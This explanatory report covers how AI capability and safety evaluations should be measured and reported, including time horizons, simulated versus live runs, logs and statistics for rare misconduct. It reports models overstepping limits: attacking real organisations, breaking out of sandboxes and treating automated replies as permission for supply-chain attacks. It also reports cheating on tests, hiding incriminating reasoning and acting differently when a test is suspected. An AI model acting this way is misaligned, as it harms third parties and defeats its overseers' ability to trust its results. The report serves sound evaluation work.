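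A census can also be incomplete without outsiders knowing, because developers have models they haven't released. Unreleased models mattered in a METR study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main result is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace otherwise didn't change, but the internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

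The few tested models are not enough to establish how large the acceleration was. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same pretrained networks as the public models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two unrelated models would. Outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

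### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to measure a trend across models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success that a program can check.

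METR calculates the horizon separately for each model. METR (2026) explained the procedure in March:

1. Estimate how long a human expert needs for each of about 230 tasks. Where people have completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. Otherwise a researcher estimates the length.
2. Have the model attempt each task several times, typically eight, and score each attempt as a pass or a failure.
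3. Give each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four separate tasks.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the task's length.

The curve is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still 4 hours.

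METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round resamples the roughly 80 task families, then the tasks in each chosen family, then the attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve.

#### Why the newest models have the widest intervals

METR can only find an upper limit for a model's horizon if the model fails some tasks, and its suite has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration at the time could have been a statistical artefact.

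METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. None is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval depends on extending the fitted curve past the longest task. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

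### From horizons to a trend

METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the time in which horizons double. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models using a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
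|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | not given for the new suite | about 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | about 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | not given | about 17 times |

The figure since 2019 combines new estimates with old ones for models that METR didn't retest. The interval for the figure since 2023 corresponds to growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 a year.

That interval comes from resampling task families, tasks and runs. It shows how much the doubling time might change with new tasks, but it treats the set of models as fixed. In the invented trend, a similar calculation gave 3.0 to 3.6 points per release, compared with 1.3 to 5.3 when scatter between models was included. METR's interval might not widen as much, because its models lie close to a straight line over a very large range. But the line since 2024 uses fewer models and has no interval, so its 89-day estimate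 is much weaker evidence.

The census argument partly applies to METR, which has tested many of the models that matter for a claim about how fast the public frontier advanced in the past. But METR doesn't promise complete coverage, and a version of its tracker with updates up to May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without horizons. A forecast for 2027 also depends on whatever drove past progress continuing, and neither kind of interval accounts for the chance that it won't.

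A trend is still easier to estimate than one model's horizon. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope may hardly change. METR (2026), a January note by one of the researchers who developed the method, says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But it defends the long-run trend, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude.

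### Sampling error and modelling choices

Another set of tasks would give a different horizon, and so would another reasonable analysis of the same tasks. The bootstrap measures only sampling error, the variation due to which task families, tasks and attempts happened to be in the data. METR's March analysis also estimated the effect of several modelling choices.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
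|---|---|
| Choice of tasks (sampling error) | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, with 0% to 60% possible |

The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve and raise the 50% horizon of strong models. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

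Errors in the human completion times can also make horizons too long. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably overestimated on average, because an upward error makes a task more likely to be listed among the longest. People have completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

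METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly kept horizons inside the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the alternatives mostly lower recent horizons, and more tasks would narrow the interval without removing such a bias. Scoring decisions matter too. METR (2026) found that the result for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how METR's scoring treated cheating.

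Bootstrap intervals do not reflect an error that affects every resampled data set, such as the one METR corrected in March 2026. METR's software had been adding a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The January doubling times predate this correction, which lowered recent horizons more than early ones, so the true figures are probably a little longer than 131 and 89 days. The change should be small for the longer trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and Opus 4.5's January horizon of 320 minutes was about six and a half doublings above GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

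Changing the task suite had a larger effect. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two figures estimate slightly different trends, and the gap between them isn't just sampling error.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026 and presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. A doubling time measured on tasks that a program can check may therefore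 be weak evidence about work that requires judgement, however many models are tested.

### General conclusions from old models

Many published papers draw conclusions about AI from models that were already behind the frontier when tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how common this is across 18,574 papers, found by searching a database of academic publications, that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. For each paper, it compares the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

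The median gap among the 12,668 papers with usable data was 10.45 index points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts (47.3% to 57.9%) stated their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer most evaluation dates because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated one. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. The inferred dates may be too late, which would make the gap look larger, or researchers who report dates may also be more likely to test recent models.

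The audit also relied on a language model to classify the papers. A large human panel was too expensive, so the researchers used other language models to check the classifications at scale. Their search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in the areas where they checked coverage. In a sample, the missed papers were broadly similar to those found, though they appeared to test models somewhat further from the frontier.

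A result from an old model still holds for that model under the conditions of the test. If GPT-4o mini, without tools, failed at a diagnosis in March 2026, that remains true whatever newer models can do. A claim that AI can't do a task is especially risky, because one success by a stronger model refutes it. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with newer models.

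## Which outputs were live, and which were simulated?

A score is evidence about a named model only if that model produced the outputs. Evaluators often call a result "simulated" without making clear whether they mean the model's outputs or the world it acted on. Readers need answers to two questions:

- Did the named model produce this output during the reported run? If it did, the output is live.
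- Were the tools, people and systems that the model dealt with real?

A model can produce live outputs in a simulated environment. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software on a simulated internet. Astra's outputs were live, but nothing it attacked was real. The reverse can also happen, as when a customer-service system sends stored replies to real customers.

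| Case | Live output? | Real world? | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live model with real tools and people | Yes | Yes | What the model did under those conditions, and what effect it had |
| Live model with mock tools or a simulated user | Yes | No | How the model behaves in this test environment |
| Stored replies replayed | No | Either | Recomputing and regrading the original run |
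| Another model or a script standing in for the named model | No | Either | Whether the harness and grader work |
| Projected figure | No output exists | Not applicable | A forecast, which depends on its assumptions |

A mock tool is a program that imitates a real one, such as a booking system with invented flights. A simulated user is usually another language model instructed to play a customer. One transcript can therefore contain live outputs from the tested model and simulated outputs from the tools and the user.

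AISI's Zero Energy test ran live models in a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every completed run. But the network had no security team, real users or cloud services, and AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. More runs would make the result for this network more precise, but they wouldn't show how the models would do against a company with people watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

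### How the cases get mixed up

Most harnesses contain code that keeps a long run going when something fails. That code can insert text the tested model never wrote into the results, or count one answer several times.

When a request fails, the error handler may insert an empty reply or a stock apology, which the grader then scores as the model's answer. A capability evaluation counts this as a failure, but a judge looking for misconduct will pass it because it contains none. If 40 of Model B's 200 scenarios had failed in this way, its clean record would be based on only the other 160.

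A cache stores answers so that the harness doesn't pay for the same request twice. If a cache in the invented comparison returned Model A's first answer to each task for the other four attempts, only 120 of the model's 600 trials would be live outputs. Model A would look perfectly consistent, and the interval for its benchmark accuracy would shrink to zero width, although one trial per task leaves an uncertainty of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

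Some services pass a refused request to a fallback model. Suppose B's safeguards blocked 120 of its 600 requests and an older model answered them. B solved 240 of the 480 tasks it handled itself, or 50%, and the older model solved 90 of its 120, or 75%. The pooled score of 55% describes neither model, and it would change if the provider adjusted its safeguards, even if both models stayed the same. A buyer of the same service may still want the 55%, but evaluators should report it as the service's score. The 50% isn't B's score on the whole benchmark either, because the blocked tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

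Finally, someone may fill in missing runs with an estimate. AISI avoided this in the Zero Energy test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and the older one in 11 of 11, and notes that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one run short. Reporting 12 out of 12 for the older model would have counted that unfinished run as a success.

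Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that whether to exclude incomplete runs, fill in missing values or use only the available data depends on the purpose of the analysis. Excluding a run is safe if it was incomplete for a reason unrelated to the model, such as AISI's infrastructure fault, but not if it timed out.

### A provenance label on every record

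The harness has to record each output's provenance, or origin, during the run. Evaluators can't reliably reconstruct it afterwards, because a cached answer looks exactly like a live one.

1. The code that obtains an output labels it at once as live, cached, replayed, fallback, script or estimate. It also saves the model name that the provider returned, which may differ from the name requested.
2. Each tool reply and user turn gets its own label, such as real, mock, snapshot or simulated, with the name of any model that wrote it.
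3. If a request still fails after the permitted retries, the harness saves the error, leaves the output empty and marks the trial as incomplete. It never substitutes other text.
4. For repeated trials, the evaluators turn the cache off or make it treat each trial number as a new request.
5. Before anyone calculates a score, a program counts the records of each kind for each model, and stops if it finds a kind that the plan didn't allow.
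6. The published results give each kind its own row and count, without an average over all of them.

For the fallback example, the report would state that B solved 240 of 480 live trials and that the fallback model solved 90 of 120. Readers could still add the two results together, but they would also see that the fallback model answered a fifth of the requests in place of B.

### What logs show that scores don't

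Labels help only with problems that evaluators expected, so someone has to read the logs to find the others. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. Besides what any run record should contain, a usable log includes every error message and the separate instructions from the benchmark, the harness and the provider.

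They recommend four steps:

- Decide what the analysis should establish. It could be whether the score reflects the model's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything unsafe.
- Check that the log contains what this question needs. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing the rules it received.
- Write criteria for labelling the transcripts, and compare the labels with human ones on transcripts that played no part in writing the criteria.
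- Count how often each label occurs among successes and among failures. If nearly all cheating happens in failed attempts, for instance, it has hardly inflated the score.

Kirgis and colleagues' own example is the airline part of τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and had LLM judges and then people check them. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

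Those averages imply that agents solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks five times out of five, which fits the finding that the tasks were broken. But the search started from tasks with low success rates, and removing such tasks always raises the average, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability. The evidence for that is the faults that people confirmed in each task.

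On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar benchmark scores. Kirgis and colleagues expect such agents to fail badly with real customers. That is plausible, but 13 tasks with one kind of simulated customer can't show how often they would fail.

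Simple keyword searches miss many refusals. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking tasks and found that agents had refused to carry out key steps. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed others that the models worded differently, so they needed a language model to look for refusals.

Reading logs can also show that a model succeeded by cheating. According to The Decoder, each of the five models in one set of AISI's hacking tests tried to get around the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the score.

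### The live web or a frozen copy?

A test on the live web is realistic but hard to repeat. Pages disappear, search results change, and someone may post the answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts, and others that went directly to a site hosting the benchmark's data.

Searching a frozen set of pages avoids most of the problems of searching the live web. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic made one of its evaluations reproducible by using a fixed index of about 100,000 human-verified web documents. A model tested in March and another tested in September can then search the same pages, and neither can affect anyone outside the test.

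The drawback is that the test no longer covers everything that makes the web difficult. A collection checked by people probably contains fewer false or malicious pages than the web does. It may also lack the pop-ups and CAPTCHAs that, as Kirgis and colleagues note, hold back web agents. And a model that runs a good search the index's makers didn't foresee may find nothing, so the index can penalise originality.

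Similarly, recorded tool replies work only while the model makes requests that are in the recording. For a new request, the harness must either report that no reply exists or have a language model invent one, which may contradict earlier replies. An invented reply lets the run continue, but it needs a separate label.

Evaluators can use the frozen version to compare models and a smaller live sample to check realism, and report the two separately. If a model scores 70% on the frozen pages and 50% on the live web, the 70% may still be a fair way to compare it with other models, but it is a poor prediction of how the model will do in use.

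### AISI's simulated and live tests

AISI has run hacking tests both on the live internet and in full simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated company network. AISI gave the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. A human reviewer stopped that attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm.

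The later test was entirely simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack.

| | Live internet | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What AISI counted | Any action against people or organisations outside the task | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Result | 10 of 122 runs | 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-5.5 |
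| Who answered the agent | Real people | Stand-ins, including automated replies |

The overall live rate of 8.2% is an average over seven models whose rates differed widely. Of the ten runs behind it, one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (2.9%) and nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%). Astra wasn't among the models with reported incidents, so there is no live rate to compare with its 29.2%.

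Sol has a rate from each test, but the live rate counts runs with unsanctioned actions, while the simulated rate counts completed attacks. Sol took unsanctioned actions in one run of the live test but completed no attacks in that test, so its live rate by the simulation's measure is zero. The simulation's 6.3% falls within the 95% interval for the live rate, 0.5% to 14.5%, but that doesn't mean the simulation predicted Sol's behaviour.

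The set-ups also differed in ways that could change the rates. Some of the live prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks that were in scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that, in the simulation, Astra proposed its attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. The live runs weren't independent of one another, since one agent left material online that later agents found and reused.

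The automated stand-ins for people also affect the results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused permission. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how careful the simulated reviewer is, and the real reviewer in July was careful enough to stop one.

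Comparing Astra with Sol inside the simulation is much fairer because both faced the same kind of environment. But Help Net Security reports percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't calculate uncertainty intervals for them. The simulation is also the better place to test a remedy. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

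### Isolated tests that weren't isolated

In July, AISI's agents had internet access by design. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets, given that the filters were also off. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

In other cases in 2026, the evaluators believed their tests couldn't reach the outside world. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Each prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model recognised that a company was real and attacked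 it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

Anthropic's search for such cases shows why a label has to record what the harness measured, not what the evaluators intended. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs it thought might have had internet access, but it missed a set of others. One of those contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no other case as severe.

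The label "offline" would have been wrong for all seven runs. Before each run, the harness should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox (the closed environment where the agent works), save the result, and cancel the run if it connects. Repeating the check during the run would catch connections that open later. AISI is also introducing checks that every task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block actions outside the task.

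### Does the model know it is being tested?

Ideally, a model should not know that it is being tested, just as a grader should not know which model wrote an answer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, breaks this blinding and can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects a grader to read its output, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real.

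The clues that reveal a test can be trivial. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite measures to prevent this. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

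A model's statements about its situation are weak evidence of what it has recognised. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as the explanation for the attack, but later withdrew that claim. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given single tool replies from the incident without the preceding text, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

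This makes later tests hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, in which case 30% would be too high an estimate of how often they would do it there. Or the statement might have been a justification like Mythos 5's, and they would have acted anyway. Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real world.

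A model may also recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, so the measure misses any such reasoning the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If such remarks become rarer in a new model, the model may be recognising fewer tests or just writing less about them.

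The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's favourable result. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Real tasks should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones. But OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results, and says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

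The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report written signs of evaluation awareness with their results, and notes that measuring unwritten awareness is still an open problem. Such a report for the invented comparison could look like this.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that it might be in a test | 50 transcripts, 5 flagged | 120 transcripts, 0 flagged |
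| No written sign | 150 transcripts, 1 flagged | 80 transcripts, 0 flagged |

B's clean record now looks less reassuring, because B suspected a test in most of the scenarios and may have recognised some of the other 80 as tests without mentioning it. A was flagged 10% of the time when it suspected a test, compared with 0.7% otherwise. A may misbehave when it thinks nothing is real, or the most artificial scenarios may also contain the most obvious temptations.

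To separate these explanations, the evaluators can run each scenario in two versions that differ only in the clues. For example, one version could use an obviously invented company name and the other a realistic one. If A misbehaves more often in the artificial version, the clues affect its behaviour, and the rate from the realistic version is the better guide to real use. If the rates are equal, either the clues don't affect A's behaviour or it recognised both versions as tests.

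## Why report capability and safety results separately?

In the invented comparison, Model A does better than Model B on capability but worse on misconduct. To combine these results into a single score for each model, evaluators would have to decide how many solved tasks make up for one case of misconduct. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell how they weighed the two.

### What an average trades away

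Suppose a leaderboard averages the capability score with the share of scenarios in which the judge found no misconduct. A gets (62 + 97)/2 = 79.5 and B gets (55 + 100)/2 = 77.5, so A ranks first. If a new version of A solved 66% of the tasks but misbehaved in 6% of scenarios instead of 3%, its combined score would rise to 80 even though its misconduct rate had doubled.

Choosing equal weights is a value judgement, because it treats one more case of misconduct per 100 scenarios as no worse than one more unsolved task per 100. B overtakes A only if safety gets more than 70% of the weight. At 70%, one case of misconduct counts as much as about 2.3 unsolved tasks. A bank and a game studio would probably choose very different weights.

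Evaluators can set a minimum safety requirement instead of averaging. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well developers have engineered an AI agent, on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. LLM judges rate features of the agent from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and the agent earns stripes based on a weighted score of these ratings. But it can't get more than one stripe if it rates below 2 on any of six safety features, such as a limit on how long it can run or a sandbox for the code it writes. The rule exists because a weakness in one of these features can cause harm that strength elsewhere doesn't offset.

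When Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, lowering that threshold from 2 to 1 moved 13 of them from one stripe to two. They also varied the scoring weights and several other settings at random 2,000 times, and no variation changed the final level of more than one agent. The safety threshold therefore mattered far more than the weights, but they set it by their own judgement and haven't validated it against actual harm. They looked only at the agents' code and documentation, so the ratings cover built-in safeguards, not behaviour. The scheme requires evidence from actual runs for more than two stripes. Readers can apply their own threshold if the safety ratings appear next to the overall level.

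### Can't or won't?

A model can get a low harm score because it lacks the skill to do harm, and a low capability score because it refuses to try. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests to break into a test computer. One attempts all 100 and succeeds 8 times. The other refuses 90 and succeeds at 8 of the remaining 10. Both succeed on 8% of the requests, but the second would probably be much more dangerous if someone got past its refusals.

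| | Does it, or tries to | Doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Can do it | The model has both the ability and the tendency | Training, a filter or a suspicion of being tested may have held it back |
| Can't do it | The attempt fails, but a more capable version with the same tendency might succeed | The result is weak evidence about what a more capable version would do |

Evaluators need two tests to place a model in this table. One measures ability, with refusals removed as far as possible, and the other measures what the model does under its normal settings. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

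In the invented comparison, the evaluators could instruct B to carry out the misconduct in each scenario, inside a sandbox. If B managed it in only 150 of the 200, it might have avoided misconduct in the other 50 because it was unable to carry it out. Only the 150 scenarios would then be evidence about its tendency, and the upper limit for its misconduct rate would rise from 1.8% to 2.4%.

A lack of capability can also raise an agent's safety rating directly. In the version of AgentStripes that Naik and colleagues tested, an agent that can't take any consequential action gets a 2 for controlling such actions, which is enough to meet the requirement. The next version will mark the feature as not applicable for these agents.

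*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, found that 11 of 22 models refused every one of the harmful requests in one set. Results on that set can't show which of the 11 is the most resistant to attack, or what any of them could do if it complied.

### When cheating counts as capability

A model's behaviour can also affect its capability score. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

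METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard rule measures what Sol achieved by permitted means. It may understate Sol's ability, because Sol could perhaps have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work, and it gives a time horizon many times longer than METR's longest task.

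Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, excluding those attempts also removed many of its failures and made it look more capable.

The scoring rule changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

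Even much less cheating could change the result of an ordinary comparison. Suppose a reviewer found that Model A had cheated in 42 of its 372 successful trials, and that Model B, which scored 55%, had never cheated. A would score 62% if those 42 trials counted as successes, 59% if they were excluded and 55% if they counted as failures. Its lead over B would therefore be seven points, four points or zero.

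Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before the run, report the cheating rate separately, and also show the capability score under the other rules. They should also fix the exploit and rerun the affected tasks if they can. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording influence how often a model cheats, so the rate describes the model under those conditions.

A lower rate of observed misbehaviour doesn't always mean a model is safer. METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably detect worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since the models might have learned to evade detection. A combined capability and safety score would improve even if that were the reason for the drop.

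### What a clean record in 200 scenarios means

An average is a sensible summary of capability when each failure has about the same consequence, such as a retry. With misconduct, one serious case can matter more than a hundred harmless ones, and serious cases are usually rare. Evaluators therefore need to count the cases, record the severity of each, and use methods that still work when the count is close to zero.

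For B's 0 cases in 200 scenarios, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 0% to 1.8%. For A's 6 cases, it runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison between them should be paired. An exact paired test uses only the scenarios in which the judge flagged one model and not the other. There are six, and A is the flagged model in all of them. If the models were equally prone to misconduct, each of the six would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all of them point to the same model is

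$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

This *p*-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two of the six flags are false alarms, as the judge's error rates suggested, *p* rises to 0.125. The evidence would also be weaker if several of the six scenarios were variations on one story.

#### The rule of three

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

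$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For B, the rule gives 3/200, or 1.5%. The exact interval has an upper limit of 1.8% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts all 5% at the upper end.

According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a claim that misconduct occurs in fewer than 0.1% of runs needs 2,995 clean runs. One confirmed case would raise the requirement to about 4,740 runs. In the invented comparison, people would also have to read about 30 clean transcripts, because the judge wrongly flags about 1% of them.

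B's 200 runs are far too few for such a claim. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs would still have a clean record over 200 runs 82% of the time. Kaur also calculates that B's clean record is 2.7 times as likely if its true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is useful evidence. But the record is only 1.1 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to tell those rates apart. Kaur concludes that existing public benchmarks are large enough for harms that occur in about 1% of runs, but much too small for rare catastrophic ones.

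All these calculations assume that runs are independent, so clustering makes them less reliable too. Repeated answers to the same prompt are clustered. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

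When an expert keeps adapting an attack to the model's replies, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A failed campaign is weak evidence of safety unless the same procedure usually succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable.

#### Chosen scenarios don't give a deployment rate

Evaluators choose scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and ordinary use may offer few such opportunities. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the test scenarios, and model A misbehaves in 3% of those and in no others. Its overall rate would be 0.003%, or 300 cases in ten million conversations. Of the figures in this calculation, only the 3% comes from the test.

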